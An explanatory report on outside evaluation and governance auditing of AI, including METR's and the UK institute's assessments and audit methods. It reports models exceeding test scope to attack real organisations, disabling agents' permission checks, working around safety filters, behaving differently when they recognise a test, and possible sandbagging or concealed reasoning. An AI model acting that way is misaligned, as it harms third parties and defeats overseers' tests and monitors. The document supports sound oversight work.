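# Third-party evaluation, governance audits and thematic assessments of AI

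## What outside checks are for, and how evaluation, audit and thematic assessment differ

In third-party checking of AI, people independent of the company that built an AI system examine the system or the company and report what they find. There are three main kinds of check. An evaluation, as most people in the field use the word, is a test of the system itself. A governance audit is an examination of how the company governs its work. A thematic assessment is an in-depth study of one issue, usually at several companies, such as how they monitor the AI agents they run internally. The systems involved range from tools that rank job applicants to the most capable general-purpose models.

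Outside checks are needed because a company that builds an AI system knows what data went into it, which tests it failed and who argued against releasing it. Users, investors and regulators mostly know what the company chooses to publish, and the company gains from a favourable account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, describes the resulting conflict of interest. The same company competes on capability and speed while it decides whether its own product is too risky to release, and its safety team comes under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early.

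A company's checks on itself can fail even when nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself, and 39% of respondents in internal surveys reported undue pressure from management.

Companies could publish more, but that would help only up to a point. They have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how to get around a safeguard, and other details mean little to non-experts. Careful companies also benefit from outside checks, because without them a careless rival can make the same safety claims at a fraction of the cost.

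### The basic terms

The terms in this field don't have settled meanings, and people use "audit" for anything from a few days of prompting a chatbot to months inside a company's records. Brundage and colleagues offer usable definitions. An *evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. *Verification* checks whether one specific claim is true or one specific commitment has been kept, such as whether a training run used as much computing power as the company declared. *Assessment* covers work that involves either or both.

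An *audit* is a more structured assessment in which a qualified person systematically examines the evidence and states a conclusion on whether claims are accurate or standards are met. *Assurance* is the degree of confidence that conclusion gives the people who rely on it. If one auditor only reads what the company sent and another spends months comparing it with logs and interviews, the second auditor's conclusion warrants more confidence, even if both reach the same one. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to show how much assurance an audit provides.

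ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, adds a distinction between verification and validation. Verification applies to things that have already happened. Validation applies to claims about an intended future use, and confirms only that the claim is plausible. An outsider can verify that a company ran a certain test in March, but can only validate the claim that its model will behave well with a hundred million users. The distinction matters for AI because many of the safety claims companies most want to make are about the future.

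The same standard sorts checks by who makes them:

- A first-party check is the company's own.
- A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that is thinking of buying it.
- A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

Whether a check is first-party or third-party depends on who controls it. A consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its direction is making a first-party check, even if the company calls it something else. This makes some "external" work hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, lists supplying extra expertise or staff time to a developer's own testing as one function of third-party assessment. That help may be valuable, but whether it is also an outside check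 depends on who decides what the helpers test and what they may report.

Regulators are also hard to classify. ISO/IEC counts a regulator that protects consumers as a second party because it represents users, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party work. Brundage and colleagues count government testing institutes as third parties, which seems sensible for AI because the institutes neither build the models nor belong to the companies that do.

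### Governance, model and application

One company often trains a model and many others build products on it, so no single check covers the whole chain. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides audits into three layers.

| Layer | What auditors examine | Access they need | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The provider's procedures, incentives, responsibilities and risk management | The most: documents, staff, facilities, details of training | Harms that emerge only when people use the system |
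| Model audit | What the trained model can and cannot do before anyone adapts it: performance, robustness, leaks of training data, truthfulness | The model and its training data | Harms that depend on context, such as unlawful discrimination |
| Application audit | One product: whether its purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how it affects people over time | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | Causes further up the chain, such as the choice of training data |

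Mökander and colleagues argue that the layers work only in combination. If model auditors document that a model handles some dialects badly, application auditors know to look for that problem in a product that uses the model. The product's logs should then go back to the company that trained the model, and governance auditors can check whether its staff read them.

Outside testing belongs to the model and application layers, and governance audits have their own layer. Thematic assessment falls outside this scheme because it follows one issue across documents, models and products. Financial supervisors know the method well. *What we publish*, a guide to the publications of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a thematic review as examining one existing or emerging risk at several firms in the same market.

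METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did something similar for AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined only the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI might start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Unlike a financial regulator, METR had to rely on companies volunteering to take part.

### One company, three tools

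Larkfield is an invented company that trains a general-purpose model and sells a hiring tool that uses the model to rank job applicants. In its published policy, the company promises that a safety committee will review the test results before every release.

Evaluators start by testing how a system behaves. They feed the hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and find that it ranks women lower for warehouse jobs. They spend two weeks trying to get the general-purpose model to help with a cyberattack, and a few attempts succeed. Reading policy documents would not have revealed either fact. But the evaluators do not learn that the safety committee met three days after the last release, or that Larkfield's engineers already work with a stronger model that no outsider has seen. Their result is also only a lower bound, since the model may behave worse than anything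 they found in two weeks.

Governance auditors read the committee's minutes, so they spot the late meeting on the first day. In interviews they learn that the head of sales can overrule the committee, but they will probably not find the problem with the warehouse jobs. Larkfield could fix every procedure they criticise and go on selling the same tool, because a committee that meets on time can still approve a bad test.

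A thematic assessment might ask Larkfield and four competitors how they retest a hiring tool after updating the model inside it. It might find that none of the five does so. An assessor who looked only at Larkfield could not have known that the failing was shared, and this changes the remedy. CGAP's *Tool 7*, guidance on thematic reviews for financial supervisors, mentions both follow-up with individual institutions and reform of the rules, and a failing common to five companies suggests reforming the rules. A thematic assessment is narrow, though, and assessors who ask about retesting will miss the cyberattack and the head of sales.

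### What an audit is made against

An auditor needs criteria to reach an audit conclusion. Without them, calling Larkfield's hiring tool "responsible" is only an opinion. ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process for determining how far specified requirements are fulfilled, and adds that someone must define those requirements beforehand so that the auditor knows what information to collect. ISO's 2026 guidelines list possible sources for the criteria, including the law, a published management standard and the organisation's own policies.

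The choice of criteria determines what an audit result means. An audit against the law shows Larkfield's customers whether the tool is legal, but covers only what legislators thought to include. An audit against a technical standard lets them compare Larkfield with its competitors, if a suitable standard exists. An audit against Larkfield's own policy shows whether the company does what it promised, but Larkfield chose the promises. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. An auditor can confirm that claim without telling the public anything useful. Real policies are better than that, though Brundage and colleagues complain that many set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and describe safeguards vaguely. They want auditors to measure companies against law and industry best practice as well, including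 practice that nobody has yet written into a standard.

Unwritten best practice is hard to audit against, and this is a long-standing problem. Mökander and colleagues noted in 2023 that standards for large language models had yet to emerge, and concluded that checking compliance alone was unlikely to give adequate assurance. They also wanted "risk audits", in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. These are worth doing, but under ISO/IEC's definition they hardly count as audits until someone has set the requirements. They are closer to evaluations, because they produce findings but no verdict on whether the company met a standard.

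In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit of frontier models. Setting criteria also creates a risk that companies will learn to satisfy the checklist while neglecting its purpose. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors combine standard evidence requirements with professional judgement, as financial auditors do.

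### High-risk systems and frontier models

Criteria are much easier to write for some systems than for others. A system is high-risk because of where people use it, such as in hiring or in a medical device, where an error can seriously harm someone's safety or rights, and it may be technically simple. A frontier model is defined by its capabilities. Laws set their own thresholds, while Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the models that meet their definition change as the field advances.

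A hiring tool has one use and affects a known group of people, so an auditor can count how many women and men it passes on to interview, but a frontier model has no fixed use. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Some of these harms can occur even while only the developer's staff are using the model.

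More than one of these categories can apply to the same product, as at Larkfield. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This seems too strict for a narrow question. An auditor can record which applicants a hiring tool rejects without knowing anything about the model inside. But without an audit of that model, it would be harder to explain the rejections or predict whether they will look the same after the next update.

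### Who does the checking, and how the field grew

Several kinds of checker are at work:

- **Non-profits.** METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research is another non-governmental evaluator that has had more than public access to models.
- **Government institutes.** The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release.
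- **Commercial firms.** Accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG sell AI audits, certification firms bring methods from product safety, and specialists such as Irregular test models for hacking ability.
- **Academics and journalists.** They usually work without the company's help.

Mökander and colleagues call work without privileged access *adversarial* and audits in which the company grants such access *collaborative*. An adversarial auditor doesn't need the company's permission and can expose a harm that the company would rather not discuss, but sees only the outside of the system. Mökander and colleagues favour collaboration for language models because outsiders can learn so little without it. Few people are available for either kind of work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI.

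The first audits were adversarial and looked for discrimination. Mökander and colleagues trace AI auditing as a field of study to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. They reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Another early study cited by Mökander and colleagues found that commercial programs for guessing gender from a photograph did worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. New York City later passed a law requiring independent audits of hiring tools.

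General-purpose models raised a different worry, that a system might be dangerous before anyone had put it to a particular use. In 2023 OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test GPT-4 before its release. The British and American government institutes later tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release too. Outsiders then began to examine companies' reasoning as well as their models. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first frontier audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels. Krywko reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and check whether a promised slowdown in development was real.

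## How outside evaluators test a model, and what a result can support

Outside evaluators try to turn a general worry, such as "this model could help hackers", into a finding that a company or regulator can use when deciding about a release. They follow much the same steps whatever the harm, and a mistake at any step limits what anyone can conclude from the final number.

### From a harm to a conclusion

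Evaluators start with a harm and an account of how a model could contribute to it. If people can already do most of the work without help, the test should focus on the part that stops them, which the Frontier Model Forum calls the bottleneck. For biological weapons, the bottleneck may be practical laboratory work, which a quiz on general microbiology would not test.

The next step is to find a claim that a test could count for or against. The claim that a model has reached "Critical", OpenAI's top risk level for hacking, is more useful than "the model is safe", which is too vague. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

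Evaluators can't directly test whether a model could attack real companies, since that would mean letting it do so. They use tasks that stand in for the harm, often poorly. A common hacking test is "capture the flag", where the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice system. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to check whether these exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. If the tasks are too easy, models pass long before they are dangerous, and if they are too hard, a dangerous model can fail all of them.

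A model can fail a test because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, no suitable tools or too little time. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability. It includes trying different prompts, supplying software tools, allowing repeated attempts and switching off the safeguards that make the model refuse.

The computing budget is also part of elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI recorded how many steps each model completed as it used more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and let some runs continue to 100 million. If AISI had stopped those runs at 10 million, it might have missed some of the models' progress. Real attackers choose their own budgets, so a model's failure under weak elicitation is poor evidence that it is harmless.

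The choice of scoring method can greatly change how capable a model appears. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack on The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a hacking evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks and, on another, 20 of 22 challenges solved at least once. Counting a challenge as solved after a single success suits hacking, because an attacker can often keep trying.

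Open-ended tasks have no hidden flag to retrieve, so a person or a model has to grade the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from an internal test called CoBench, in which the model diagnoses real engineering problems from Anthropic's past. Another model grades each diagnosis against the cause that engineers found. This makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but any bias in the grader affects the scores.

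Readers also need a baseline to tell whether a score is alarming or normal. AISI's baseline for The Last Ones was a human expert, who it estimated would need about 20 hours. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for the older model, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges at the "Elite" level.

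Human baselines become less useful once models surpass them. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

The conclusion should cover only what was tested. A success is easy to interpret. Larkfield's evaluators got its model to help with a cyberattack, which shows that the model can do so. A failure shows only that one version of the model, with certain tools and a certain budget, did not complete the task. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, because small changes in the prompt can change a score.

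### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Testing what a model *can* do requires a different method from testing what it *tends* to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. To measure ability, evaluators push the model as hard as they can and look for its best performance. When measuring tendency, they set up ordinary-looking situations, leave the model a choice and count how often it chooses badly. They avoid pushing hard in these tests because doing so would distort the count.

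A test designed to measure a model's skill can also reveal its tendencies, as happened in one AISI test. AISI was using a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network to measure how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack, and had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That rate doesn't predict how the model would behave in ordinary use, because it had been told to hack something and its hacking safeguards were off. But a score for skill alone would not have shown the problem. AISI has since tested for this sort of tendency on purpose, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI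 models.

Outside evaluators don't always assess a model's alignment, meaning roughly whether its behaviour fits its developer's intentions. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5, it examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. A test with them on shows what a member of the public could get from the model, while a test with them off shows how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed or didn't apply to someone with special access. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, and its system card lists the form used in each test.

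Refusal rates are a typical result of testing a model with its safeguards on. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of not being refused, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past the refusals. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk, so a persistent attacker might lose access first, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how likely that is.

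### How much a clean result proves

Many safety tests find no failures, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An example would be a test in which Larkfield's model never gives dangerous instructions in 300 trials where a user asks for them indirectly.

If each trial fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators want to know how high p could be before a clean run became hard to believe. By convention they draw the line where a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

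(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 trials, this gives 3/300, or 1%. As a check, 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049, just under 5%.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
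| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure, not that the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

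A test of 300 trials can easily miss much lower failure rates. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time, then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Some of the behaviour that worries developers is rarer still. Anthropic's monitoring of staff use of Mythos 5.1 before its release caught the model working around safety filters and, very rarely, starting other AI agents with their permission checks disabled. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. At exactly 0.01%, a test of 300 trials would have only a 3% chance of catching one.

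The calculation still works if the model fails once, but the upper limit on the plausible failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. With one failure in 300 trials, a failure rate of up to about 1.6% is plausible.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluators wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and the model nearly always reacts to a scenario in the same way, they have closer to 30 trials than 300, and the ceiling is about 10%. The same problem arises with 300 prompts that reword a few ideas. A developer who fixes every failure and then passes the same test has learned even less, because the fixes may work only on the prompts in the test.

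The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The rate p is an average over the mix of situations the evaluators chose, and real users bring a different mix. Some users deliberately search for wording that works, and others can copy it once it is found. For hostile users, the average matters less than the worst case, and random trials are a slow way to find the worst case.

### Models that recognise a test

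The assumption that tests resemble real use has become harder to defend because many models can now detect that they are being tested, which developers call *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model aware of the test and capable of deception could seem harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. In the formula, such a model would have one failure rate in tests and another in use. More trials, even three million clean ones, would measure the first rate more precisely but would not reveal the second.

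There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treated a situation as a test and whether this shaped what it did. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, noted that both were true of Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, and of Mythos 5.1 in 35%. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

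A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko described an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to have set them. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company.

A related problem in ability tests is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. It also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

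Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should assume, when designing tests, that a model may understand its situation and reason strategically, and should use game theory to check the logic of safety arguments that depend on tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators must find ways to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right. Tests can reveal problems earlier than records of real use, but they may not be as realistic.

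### METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published with the model on 1 September 2026, shows how an outside evaluation works when time is short. METR assessed how far the model could automate AI research and development. If AI systems could do that work themselves, progress might become too fast for people to control.

METR (2026) based its judgement mainly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and ways of keeping it under control, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to Anthropic's research. METR also drew on its earlier work on frontier models and on a source it could not disclose.

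METR then had ten business days to run tests of its own, through a connection that let it see the model's reasoning. It used three:

- Sunlight, in which the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report.
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning.

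Mythos 5.1 generally did better than the models that were publicly available at the time. On the speedrun it was much better than Anthropic's earlier models Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. On the other two tasks, which require more judgement, it fell short of human experts. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had the same impression.

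METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably, but gave no figure. It also doubted an earlier survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

The evidence was narrower than the 212 scores suggest. METR ran three of the tests itself and would have had few ways of noticing mistakes in Anthropic's scores. METR's own results agreed with the interview, which is reassuring, but the interviewee worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

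In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research remained low. That is true, but a hurried reader could mistake it for an endorsement. METR had stated that it was not checking whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies. One of those thresholds is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and METR said only that it suspected the model was not capable enough for that.

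METR relied heavily on Anthropic partly because it was running out of tests that were hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) had tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on the earlier Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. When a model solves nearly every task evaluators have, most of the remaining evidence is inside the company, in its records and its staff's experience of using the model. METR later got much more of this evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

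### The UK institute's network test

AISI's test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, relied much less on the company's own claims. AISI had been building harder networks since Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones in April. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, had no weakness deliberately left for the models to find.

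| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

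Some test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the hacking safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The formula for clean results also works here, with failure to solve as the event that never occurred. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, which puts its success rate at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra the figure is 76%, if unfinished runs are excluded. These results are far stronger than those for The Last Ones, where the best model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The Zero Energy runs show that the models can break into that network consistently, but because they all used the same network,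 they count as only one example of a well-defended company network.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" level, which OpenAI defines as having either of two abilities. The conclusion seems right for the first, attacking well-defended targets when given only a goal, although a company with staff watching for intruders overnight would be better defended than Zero Energy was. The evidence is weaker for the second, exploiting unknown flaws in many real critical systems, because GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges.

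GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed every time, so AISI could show that Zero Energy was hard enough to separate one generation from the next. But the newer models solve it every time, which means AISI can't use it to measure how much better their successors are. AISI will need another network for that, and the last one took five months.

### Why testing the final version is not enough

Outside evaluators have usually tested the version of a model that a company was about to release. That version is the right one for judging what the public could do with the model, but not for judging risks that arise before release, because the company's own staff may have used the model for months by then.

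*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company, where a misaligned model might start running on its own or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it, and testing the model alone cannot reveal this. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the findings of the final test. Apollo Research cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

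If outside evaluators test models only shortly before release, they will also miss models that a developer does not plan to release. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 mentions two other models that the company discussed in its August 2026 risk report and has no plans to release publicly.

Companies have reasons to be more selective about when they give outsiders access. In 2025, a year before Apollo Research made its argument, the Frontier Model Forum said developers should involve outside assessors when a test is most likely to be informative, particularly as a model approaches a danger threshold. Testing every early version would cost a lot, and further training could make the results obsolete. For example, METR's summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 but described observations from 23 September, of a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". The weakness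 of the Forum's position is that the developer decides when a threshold is near, usually based on its own tests.

To address the risk from internal use, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before staff could use it, and it monitors all of the model's activity, including its written reasoning. Testing before internal use addresses the timing problem, but it is a first-party check, so outsiders still have to take the company's word for the result.

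AISI has suggested a middle course of testing a model throughout its life, whenever something happens that could raise the risk. One trigger would be a model outperforming all earlier ones while still in training. Others would be a major update after release, a new tool such as web search, or an outside discovery that lets users get more out of an existing model. This approach would cost less than constant testing, but outsiders can act on the first trigger only if someone at the company tells them. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees, and in November 2026 it announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI that covers training and internal use as well as evaluations.

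## How a governance audit of an AI company works

Governance auditors check whether a company makes, records and enforces its safety decisions as it claims. They borrow most of their method from financial auditing. They agree with the company on what to examine, find out who decides what, collect documents, interview staff and test the company's controls. Then they let the company correct mistakes, grade their findings and issue a conclusion.

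METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a well-documented example from a frontier developer. A risk report is a company's own written argument about the risks of its models and why they are acceptable. The series began in 2025 with a pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. METR spent about ten weeks on its review. It checked the report's argument rather than the whole company, so it did little or nothing on some steps of a full governance audit.

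### Scope and criteria

The auditors and the company first agree on which models, risks and time period the audit covers, what the auditors may see and what they may publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, covers sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had listed nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. For each main claim in Anthropic's report, METR assessed whether the evidence was presented clearly and fully and whether the reasoning was sound, and said whether it agreed with the claim.

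Those criteria suit an argument, but to judge conduct, auditors usually start from the company's own policy, and its wording can cause problems. Larkfield, the invented company with the hiring tool, promises that its safety committee will review test results before every release. Suppose the policy also requires the committee's written sign-off. If Larkfield counts only new models as releases, it could loosen a filter or give the hiring tool new standing instructions without review, and auditors who accept that definition would still find full compliance.

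Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope as problems emerge, and to set their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. Companies understandably object that they can't budget for an audit without limits. One compromise would be to fix the scope but let the auditors publish a list of the additions they requested and the company refused.

### Who decides what

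Auditors next list the decisions that matter for safety, such as starting a large training run, letting staff use a new model, releasing it or weakening a safeguard. For each decision, they note who proposes it, who must agree, who can overrule them and what written record it leaves. Then they follow a recent decision from the first proposal to the launch, which accountants call a walkthrough. At Larkfield, auditors learned from interviews that the head of sales can overrule the safety committee. A walkthrough of a few launches would show whether that happened in any of them.

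Auditors should also find out who inside the company criticises its safety work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for example, wrote its own review of the pilot report, and METR received a draft. An internal review is a first-party check, however frank, but an auditor can compare it with the final report. If the final report leaves out a problem that the internal critics raised, the auditor can ask who decided to omit it.

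METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy relating to sabotage.

### Documents and interviews

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or explain each one. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

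The checklist led to what was probably the pilot's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A model under such pressure may learn to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, but it would probably have gone uncorrected without METR's follow-up question.

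Auditors also need to know that the documents are complete, and the company itself may not know this. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

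An auditor can't count on the company finding the missing files by chance, so it helps to take each list from records kept by people with no reason to leave anything out. At Larkfield, the list of releases should come from the engineers' deployment logs rather than the safety committee's minutes, which would omit any release that skipped the committee.

Interviews let auditors compare the documents with what people remember. METR asked to speak to employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist and so could not repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

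One interview provides little evidence, and people who volunteer may be unusually loyal or unusually angry. In a full audit, the auditors would use their list of decisions to choose whom to interview. At Larkfield, they would want to interview the engineer who pressed the button and any committee member who voted against, and ask each of them about particular days.

### Whether the controls worked

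A control is a routine step meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a sign-off, a limit on access or an automatic filter. Auditors test separately whether a control is well designed, meaning that it would work if everyone followed it, and whether people or machines actually followed it throughout the audit period. For example, a committee that receives test results only an hour before launch is a badly designed control, even if it never misses a meeting. A committee that receives them earlier is better designed, but it still fails in operation if a hurried team sometimes bypasses it.

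METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, has an example of each problem. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. Even a perfect monitor would have missed anything in the other 90%, so this was a weakness in design, and METR recommended coverage closer to 100%. Anthropic also ran an automated scan of the model's training environments for tasks that rewarded seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, which was a small failure in operation. Staff did a basic check of the ones it had missed.

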